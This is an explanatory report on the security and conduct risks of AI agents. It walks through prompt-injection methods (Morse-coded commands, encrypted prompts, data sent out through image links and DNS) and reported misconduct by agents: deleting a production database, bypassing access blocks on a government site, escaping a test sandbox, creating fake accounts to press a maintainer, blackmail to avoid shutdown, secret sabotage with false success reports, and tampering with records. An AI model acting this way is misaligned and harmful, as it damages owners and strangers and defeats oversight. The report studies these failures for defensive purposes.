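In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of financial work. They built 31 simulated workplaces, based on real regulatory cases, for jobs such as lending, insurance and payments. Each had a database that the agent could change, so the researchers could check whether an attack had led to a forbidden action or only to a bad answer. They identified 107 weaknesses and tried eight techniques on each, for a total of 856 attacks.

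The average attack success rate ranged from 50.0% for Qwen3-Max to 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the payment scenarios, the rate was 41.1% for Qwen3-Max, 8.9% for Haiku and 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These success rates cover more than theft. Only four of the 31 scenarios involved payments, and an attack also counted as a success if the agent leaked information or hid a violation from an audit. Half the attacks were jailbreaks, which use prompts such as role play to get a model to break its rules. The test dates from January 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones it covered.

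In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each failed only one of the 80 payment tasks, and none of them overspent or made a wrong payment. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks with dishonest charges or other adversarial conditions, but GPT-6 Luna passed only two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

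So a company's best model can be reliable while another of its models gives money away. Owners may not know which model their agent product uses, and it may be a cheaper one than the model that did well in the company's tests.

Most of the losses in this benchmark would also have been easy to prevent. Repeat charges and prices above the seller's list made up 112 of the 141 recorded scams. Ordinary software can check a bill against earlier receipts and the listed price without relying on the model's judgement.

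### Why a low rate per attempt can mislead

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50% after 69 attempts and about 63% after 100. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so a success rate that sounds low for one email may still be a serious risk for an agent that reads its owner's mail all year.

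Real attempts are rarely independent, though, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. It overestimates the risk when an agent that resists one attack also tends to resist the next. Yang and colleagues report how many weaknesses were exploited by at least one of their eight techniques, which makes it possible to check the formula. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.7% of attempts succeeded, so the formula predicts that about 43% of weaknesses would be exploited. The actual figure was 26%. For Sonnet 4.5, it predicts about 46%, and the actual figure was 21%.

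Attacks succeeded less often per attempt against Haiku than against Sonnet, but at least one technique worked on more of Haiku's weaknesses. Owners might therefore prefer Haiku if they expect a single opportunistic attack, and Sonnet if they expect a persistent attacker.

The formula underestimates the risk when the attacker learns from each failure. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, the original emails had a 0.67% success rate, so 45 independent attempts would have had about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacking model reached 96.7% by rewriting the email after each failure. Most real attackers get less feedback than that model did, but they can first test emails on their own copy of an agent.

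If an attacker sends one email to 10,000 owners and each agent has a 1% chance of obeying it, about 100 agents will obey on average, whether or not they fail independently. But if all the agents use the same model, they may nearly all resist one version of the email and nearly all obey another. This matters especially to a bank or an insurer that covers many of the owners, because it could face many losses at once.

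Small tests can also miss a failure rate high enough to matter. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on 26 adversarial tasks, but a model that fails 10% of such tasks would still get a perfect score about 6% of the time. The tests don't include everything that limits a real attacker, either. For example, an agent may report a suspicious email to its owner, and the owner or the bank can then block the sender or freeze the account before the next attempt.

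### The Grok and Bankr theft

In May 2026 an attacker used a gifted token and an encoded message to steal cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X. The wallet came from Bankr, a service that lets people make cryptocurrency transactions by posting messages. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet.

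This arrangement was unusually risky for Grok because anyone on X can ask it a question and influence its public reply, whereas most people decide what their own accounts post. A stranger who got Grok to write the right sentence could therefore send commands to the wallet.

According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first sent Grok's wallet a Bankr Club Membership token, which unlocked its full transfer powers. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok translated it into English in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot and asked it to send DRB, a cryptocurrency token. The bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's holder and transferred 3 billion DRB to the attacker, who quickly moved the tokens to another wallet and sold them.

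Some details are uncertain because the original message is gone. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* relied on other posts for the Morse code and reported that the message may also have used formatting tricks. BeInCrypto valued the transfer at about $174,000 at the time, while the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000.

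The attack worked because Bankr allowed a public reply from Grok to authorise a transfer. Grok had only decoded a puzzle and posted the answer, which would be harmless almost anywhere else. According to Bankr's founder, an earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies to stop one AI system from injecting instructions into another, but the company dropped this block when it rewrote the software. It has since added a stricter one.

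The wallet's design also mistakenly let an outsider expand what the wallet could do by sending it a membership token, which nobody on the wallet's side had to accept. A limit on transfer size or a list of approved recipients might still have stopped the theft by giving the bot a reason to refuse the order, even though it appeared to come from the right account.

Bankr's founder reported that about 80% of the funds came back, which left about $35,000 missing at BeInCrypto's valuation. CryptoSlate found reports that the attacker was keeping some of the tokens as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called it theft and said that the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community obtained his personal details. If so, most of the money came back because the attacker failed to stay anonymous, which owners can't count on.

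A larger reported loss is much weaker evidence. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) says that an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens to a stranger who had asked for about $320. The incident may have been staged, and the valuation of the tokens at about $450,000, around 1,400 times the request, is the operator's own. Even if the transfer was genuine, the original report described it as an error, and most of the loss would be due to the agent's mistake rather than a hijacking because the stranger asked for so little.

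## How does a hijacked agent leak data and harm its owner's customers?

Stolen data is harder to notice than stolen money because copying a record leaves the original in place. If the owner is a firm, many of the records describe its customers, who may not know that the firm uses an agent.

### The three ingredients of a leak

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text the attacker could have written, and has some way to send information out.

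Willison gives the example of an email with instructions for an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails to a stranger and then delete them. The attack can work if the assistant reads the whole mailbox and can send mail, because it then has all three ingredients.

The owner can prevent this leak by removing any one of these conditions. If the assistant works in a separate mailbox that never receives reset emails, it may obey the attacker but will find nothing to forward. If software passes it only mail from a few verified senders, it never reads the attacker's email. If it can read mail but can't send anything, the reset emails don't reach the attacker, though it could still do damage inside the mailbox, such as deleting them.

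Web addresses are an easily overlooked way for an agent to leak data. An address can carry extra text, which whoever runs the server can read. An agent with no email tool can therefore leak a password by loading an image from an attacker's server with the password in the image's address. The agent can also put the password in a link's address, which sends it to the attacker if the owner clicks. Willison considers the possible routes almost limitless.

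Willison notes that AI companies have usually fixed such leaks by blocking the route the attacker used. This helps people who use a finished product, but not an owner who connects tools from several suppliers, because one tool may open private files while another loads web pages. A single tool can also have all three ingredients. GitHub's own tool server could read posts from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

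### EchoLeak and later leaks of the same kind

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak its user's confidential data. They named the flaw EchoLeak. The attacker didn't need an account at the victim's company, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. The leak happened when the victim next asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with the internal files it needed for the answer.

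*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past three barriers. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection let the email through because it read like an ordinary request to an employee. A second filter removed web links from Copilot's answers but missed links in a less common format. The researchers used that format for an image, which the app loads without a click, and put the stolen data in the image's address. Finally, the app accepted images only from approved sites, so the researchers sent the image request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, and the victim would have seen at most a broken image.

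Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a data leak in a working product. That is doubtful, since Willison's list of similar exploits starts with ChatGPT in April 2023. EchoLeak was a demonstration, not a theft. Aim Security reported it privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and neither Microsoft nor later analyses found evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft still rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

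The same paper describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research mode that worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive data in the user's Gmail, put it in a web address and visit that address. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the visit might not show up in the user's browser or in the monitoring software on their employer's computers.

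Many firms keep their customer records in Salesforce, which also sells agents, called Agentforce, that work with those records. In a more recent case, researchers at Zenity Labs typed hidden instructions into the kind of web form that prospective buyers use to leave their details. When a firm's agent later processed the entry, it looked up other accounts and sent out company names and deal sizes, according to Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. The agent could have sent anything else it had access to, including customers' contact details.

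Salesforce had a control that removed links to untrusted sites, but the researchers got the data out through DNS, the system computers use to look up web addresses. Zenity reported the flaw in June 2026 and Salesforce fixed it on 18 August, again by blocking the route the data took out. The other two ingredients are harder to remove because a sales agent is of little use if it can't read enquiries from strangers or look at the firm's accounts.

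Some companies have been slower. A researcher at the security company Adversa got xAI's Grok to leak users' chats by encrypting instructions on a web page and supplying the key. The encryption hid the instructions from filters, but Grok decoded them when a user asked for a summary of the page. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that Grok was still leaking data in August, two months after the warning. In the same week, another demonstration got Copilot to reveal a password.

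### Card details and phishing mail in ten of ten trials

In an early test in February 2025, researchers at Columbia University and the University of Maryland examined how easily an agent gives up its owner's data. They gave card details to Computer Use, an Anthropic agent that operates a computer, and invented a smart refrigerator with a convincing website and Reddit posts about it. The posts directed the agent to the website, which offered technical specifications in return for card details entered in a form.

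The agent filled in the form in all ten trials when it reached the website through a Reddit post. When the researchers sent it directly to the site, it refused or failed to fill in the form in all ten. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the agent's trust in well-known platforms. The most effective posts had no pictures and simply told the agent to visit the site.

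In another ten trials, the malicious site told the agent to email one of the user's contacts, such as "Mom". The agent sent the message from the user's Gmail account every time. Five of the emails asked for money and the other five for card information.

These trials began after the agent had reached the attacker's post, so they don't show how often an agent would come across one. Ten trials are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. For the phishing test, the researchers had to put the user's email login into the agent's instructions. Many owners now give their agents access to their email.

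Later models can be much harder to fool. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to extract a file of secrets from an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none of them got the secrets. If the emails had been independent attempts, the success rate per email would be below about 0.05% with 95% confidence.

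But the attempts weren't independent. After about 500 emails, the agent noted in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise, and obvious attacks made it more suspicious of the emails it processed alongside them. Irarrázaval later had it read each email separately. The agent was also told never to reveal that particular file or reply to emails, so attackers got little feedback. An ordinary assistant's task is harder because it must share some private information with some people. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacking model, which learned from its failures, did far better against a Claude model of the same generation.

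Products released since the Columbia study have failed too. In June 2026 the security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, into leaking credentials, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026). A month later, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in ten days, with Anthropic's Claude for Chrome among the targets.

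### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

In August 2025 thieves copied customer records from many firms that used Drift, a chat agent from the company Salesloft that talks to potential buyers. They didn't have to fool an AI model, because they had the OAuth tokens that Drift held to do its work. These tokens are keys that let one program into another without a password. Intruders had been in Salesloft's development platform between March and June and had stolen the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott.

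Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that from 8 to 18 August the thieves used the tokens to export records from the firms' Salesforce accounts. These covered customer accounts, sales prospects, users and support cases. The thieves then searched the records for passwords and keys to cloud services. A customer who had pasted a password into a support request could therefore have their own systems broken into as well.

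On 9 August the thieves also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

Larsen told the news site CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That isn't a count of confirmed thefts, and it doesn't include the people described in the records. A single break-in at one supplier provided keys to hundreds of firms, whereas an attacker using EchoLeak would have had to get an email to each victim. The firms could have limited the loss by giving Drift access to fewer records, but choosing a better model or warning the agent about suspicious messages would not have prevented the break-in.

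### The main incidents of 2026

The clearest case of harm to customers in 2026 involved Meta's own support assistant, which helps people who have lost access to their Instagram accounts. When attackers asked, it sent password-reset links for other people's accounts to email addresses the attackers controlled. Some attackers first used a VPN to appear to be in the account holder's region, according to *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026).

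Meta notified at least 20,225 people that attackers had compromised their Instagram accounts, according to a legal filing reported in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026). The attacks began around 17 April, and Meta discovered them on 31 May. The attackers could read private messages, birth dates and contact details, but Meta said it didn't know what they had looked at. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were safe from this attack, according to *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026).

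Meta said in its filing that the AI tool "worked properly" and blamed separate code that failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. Even if that is true, the case is relevant to agents because the assistant was a confused deputy: it could reset passwords but had no reliable check on whom it was resetting them for. The attackers could talk to it directly, so they didn't need hidden text. A few lines of ordinary code could have stopped them by comparing the email address they gave with the one on the account.

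Another incident resembled the Drift theft. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for other companies, used an outside AI tool called Context.ai. Attackers broke into Context.ai, took over the employee's Google work account and used it to reach some of Vercel's systems. They compromised the credentials of a "limited subset of customers", according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026). Borecraft (2026) reports that, according to Context.ai, hundreds of accounts across many organisations may have been affected.

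In June, thieves again used OAuth tokens to get from a supplier to its customers, this time through Klue, a business-intelligence platform. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed the breach had affected them. Klue isn't an agent, but this kind of theft threatens any service that holds credentials for other companies' data.

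Agents also exposed data without any attacker. Corvin (2026) reports in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* that coding agents posted more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 firms in public code repositories, and that some showed customer records. Tangermann also mentions an in-house agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user data to people not authorised to see it.

### What can happen to the owner's customers

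Customers have had their records exposed and their accounts taken over, as in the Drift and Instagram cases. Criminals can also use exposed records to commit further crimes. Some firms affected by the Drift theft believe the thieves wanted customers' contact and support information for later attacks, according to McDermott. A fraudster who knows about a customer's open support case can write a far more convincing message than one who has only an email address.

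Service agents can now issue refunds, change account details and reset passwords, according to *When AI Agents Take Actions* (Willing, 2026). The Instagram attackers abused password resets, but Willing describes refund fraud as a risk and gives no recorded case. The firm would usually bear the first loss from a false refund. A customer would lose out if an attacker changed the payment details on the customer's account and collected money the firm owed them.

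A hijacked service agent could also give customers false instructions, such as to pay a bill into a new account. Customers would have little reason to doubt a message in the firm's own chat window, and if they followed the usual advice to contact the company directly, they would reach the same agent. None of the incidents above involved this, but a security flaw at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, nearly made something similar possible. Its database was open to the internet, and researchers found credentials there that would have let an attacker take over any agent's identity, according to Willing.

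Scams in the owner's name have worked in tests, including the Columbia trials. The emails in those trials went to one contact at a time, but a firm's agent may be able to email all the firm's customers from its real address.

Criminals have begun to try attacks on email assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with one message for the human reader and hidden instructions for an AI assistant. The finding does not show that any assistant followed those instructions.

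After such an attack, a firm may struggle to work out which customers to warn. Logs of an employee's fraud show who did what and when, but when an agent acts, Willing notes, the log often records only that the "System" carried out a command, not the message that prompted it.

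## Do agents cheat their owners or other people when no attacker is involved?

An agent can delete a database, break into a website or deceive a stranger even when no one has hijacked it. It may have misunderstood its instructions, or kept pursuing a goal when it should have stopped. Its training may have made it dishonest, or its supplier may have interests that conflict with the owner's. One incident can fit several of these explanations, and the agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence for any of them.

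### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the widely used coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers try out changes. It found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live customer database.

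In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, says the agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. Railway's system didn't require confirmation. It also kept the backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest remaining backup was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. PocketOS eventually got its data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*.

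When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a model explaining an earlier action writes a plausible account from the record available to it, and that account may not match what caused the action. The Verge also advised readers to be skeptical of the chatbot's version.

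OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, which is only partly right, because the agent's rules told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The agent was mistaken about what the volume contained. It also used a token that nobody had provided for the job, which would have been a failure even if the volume had held nothing important.

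A more straightforward mistake occurred in one of Anthropic's own security tests. Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company, and its instructions described the network as having no internet access. A configuration error had left the internet open, and the model attacked a real company with a similar name, downloading its users' data in bulk and deleting records. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, as one would expect if it had genuinely misunderstood the situation.

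### The Medicare portal and other closed doors

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines encountered access blocks on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reportedly bypassed the blocks repeatedly and entered non-public areas of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

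The agent's task was to find information about spending, and nothing indicates that anyone told it to break in. A human researcher who hit the same blocks would probably have emailed the agency or reported that the figures weren't available. The agent treated the blocks as obstacles when it should have stopped.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In the best-known case, an agent broke out of OpenAI's isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, has since examined how criminal and privacy law might apply when an agent breaks into a system without human direction.

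In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, Nolan (2026) describes further cases found by outside researchers. Some agents, apparently OpenAI's, searched the web for access keys that people had carelessly left exposed and used them to get data from an FBI crime statistics website. The data was public, and almost anyone could have applied for a key, so the agents had only got around a restriction on bots. Other agents exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa, and some left each other links on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

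These agents were looking up spending on medicines, crime figures and cancer rates, which an ordinary owner might also ask for. Agents can therefore be too persistent even when nobody has told them to hack. OpenAI appears to have been running these agents itself. If a firm's own agent were this persistent, the firm might get the figures it wanted but also a complaint from the website's operator.

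### Fake accounts in a UK government test

The best-documented case of an agent deceiving strangers comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, which had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code, and created several fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

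The conditions were unusually permissive. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and the instructions didn't forbid deceiving people. In some runs, an error also led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond its intended limits to complete the task. The error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and still went outside the exercise.

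Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 runs. Nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The runs weren't independent, though, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The attack on the maintainer was also far more serious than most of the other actions.

One defence of Mythos 5 is that it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise. Its reasoning described the people it targeted as simulated "personas", but at another point it wrote that GitHub was "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this defence in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with simulated tools. They stopped the model just before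 it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even after all 16 edits. A simple misunderstanding can't explain this, because the model kept attacking after the corrected facts had changed its answers. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

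It also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers keep such files for their coding tools. Järviniemi and colleagues found many invalid arguments like this, and every one supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

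Anthropic called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count of nine runs out of 43 and notes that the safeguards used on its general-release models were off.

Anthropic had already corrected itself over a similar case. In July it disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during other security tests, and said the models had believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that Claude's written output did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. In the worst of those incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's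 database. In replays, the model stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

It is unclear whether Mythos 5 learned this in training. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they didn't become more common as training went on, and the company couldn't identify a root cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the cause is training that favours finishing tasks, but describe their evidence as relatively indirect. The deception always served the task, so it could equally count as an extreme case of over-persistence.

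Later Claude models did much better in a larger test of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic tentatively credits changes in training. The institute is less sure, because the newer Claude models more often wrote that they might be in a test, and they may act differently when they don't suspect one. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that the results from its tools were fabricated.

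### When the owner profits from the dishonesty

A dishonest agent doesn't necessarily cost its owner anything. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, agents run simulated vending machine businesses for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). In a version published in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on the same street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

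*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements during the simulation. The model also told suppliers about better offers that didn't exist, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, and put threats in business emails. Customers who were owed refunds lost money, but those who bought drinks presumably gained whenever an agent broke a price-fixing deal and charged less. The owner would have gained from nearly all of these acts, at least until someone complained or sued.

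The models apparently knew they were in a simulation, and the problem in a real shop was very different. A Claude agent running an office shop lost its owner money by giving indiscriminate discounts and too many free items. Anthropic then added a second agent as its boss, which cut the number of discounts by about 80% and halved the giveaways. But the boss still approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

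People also seem readier to cheat through a machine than to do it themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. When they could give a machine a general goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, more than 84% cheated.

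Setting goals this way let people profit from a lie without telling it or asking for it. Owners do something similar when they tell an agent to maximise revenue and don't ask how. The stakes in the experiment were small and nobody faced the victim of a fraud, so the percentages won't carry over to business. But the study gives a reason to doubt that owners will always check carefully for dishonesty by their agents when they profit from it.

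Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for language models and for human agents. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

Newer models still vary widely in how often they help hide misconduct. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a founder was closing a start-up and had paid himself $35,000 out of money due to its investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the 11 investors a figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that left out the payment, and removed the payment from the accounts when the founder asked. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment. In 20 runs per model,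 DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records every time, GPT-5.5 13 times, Claude Opus 4.8 once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never.

### Agents that turn on their owners

In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 worked against the founder. It passed facts from his files to the lawyer and, after he told it to stop acting, warned the investors not to rely on the notice. An agent that does this can expose an innocent owner if it has misread the evidence, though many people would sympathise with it. Lynch and colleagues argue that it should simply have refused to help further.

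Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models that managed email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Other companies' models did the same, some nearly as often.

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The researchers had planted both the threat and the means of blackmail in a handful of emails, and left the model few other options. A model might also have recognised that the scenario was staged and played along. The researchers partly answered this last objection with a variant of the experiment, in which Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. Play-acting therefore doesn't seem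 to explain the result. But few real inboxes contain a secret so easily used for blackmail, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

In their 2026 sequel, Lynch and colleagues make a more modest case for such scenarios. They searched deliberately for failures and warn against using the rates to rank models. They think the scenarios provide concrete examples that developers can measure and guard against.

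In one of these examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent in a fictional AI project and sabotaged a planned experiment it objected to. In 11 of 20 runs, it secretly interfered, for instance by replacing the experiment's data with zeros and reporting success. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though several openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did, and the researchers had partly used Gemini to refine the scenario.

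A simpler experiment gives stronger evidence about cause. Claude models had to judge whether another AI model had followed its operator's instructions, which it had in fact refused to do on ethical grounds. When the prompt stated that an honest verdict would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong verdict in 85.6% of cases. When the prompt attached that consequence to the opposite verdict, the rate fell to 16.7%. The transcripts were the same, so the stated consequence must have made the difference. A stricter definition of following instructions reduced the original rate to 6.7%, mainly because the model then often declined to give a verdict. The result matters to owners who use one model to check another's work, although the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to defend.

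### Suppliers with interests of their own

An agent can also shortchange its owner because its supplier earns more that way. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the hypothetical example of a hidden instruction to favour certain sellers, but the incentive predates AI agents. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own shopping comparison service a prominent place in search results and demoting its rivals. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Google's users could still scroll down to see the other results, whereas someone who sends an agent to buy a kettle may never see the alternatives.

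The conflict of interest is clearest when a company both sells advertising and supplies the agent. Meta, for example, earns nearly all its revenue from advertisers, and its agent, Muse, can shop for users. This gives Meta a motive to favour advertisers but doesn't show that it has done so. A supplier could also favour its own payment service, or a more expensive model that uses more of the customer's credit.

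This kind of disloyalty would be hard to prove from a single purchase, because the agent could give a plausible reason for nearly any choice. Someone would have to send many identical requests and compare the results with what was on sale. In the Claude incidents, repeating the task with a clearer instruction helped to separate a mistake from something worse. That test might reveal little here if the supplier's hidden instructions outrank the owner's.

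### How often does this happen outside tests?

Nobody can reliably say how often agents cheat their owners or other people when no attacker is involved, because researchers have measured failures in situations they built to produce them, and reports of public incidents don't include how many tasks went well.

In the largest search so far, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million of its internal transcripts after finding its first incidents, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found four incidents, across seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity. These counts don't give a meaningful rate of harm, because most of the agents probably had no chance to harm an outsider. The transcripts also came from training and testing, not from customers, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

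Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. UK AISI reported in August that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. The Medicare breach, which became known later, weakens this reassurance for agents in general, because that agent was only doing research. However, the breach involved a different company's model, and OpenAI's agents seem to have been working for OpenAI itself.

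Agents' mistakes have harmed ordinary owners, including PocketOS and Summer Yue, whose inbox an agent deleted. In at least one case, an agent in ordinary use also acted against a stranger. Lynch and colleagues recount that a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular charting library, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

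Such cases become public because the damage was obvious or the victim wrote about it. A false statement to a supplier, an ignored refund request or a slightly overpriced purchase would usually go unnoticed, and an owner who profited would have little reason to report it. Published incidents are therefore better evidence about deleted databases than about less visible dishonesty, which could be rare or common without changing the public record much.

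## How large could the damage be, and how large is it so far?

A hijacked agent can usually steal only what its owner lets it spend. Large losses would come from hijacking many agents, because an attacker can reach thousands with little more effort than it takes to reach one. Criminals have begun to try this, but the recorded thefts are small.

### Why one attack can reach many owners

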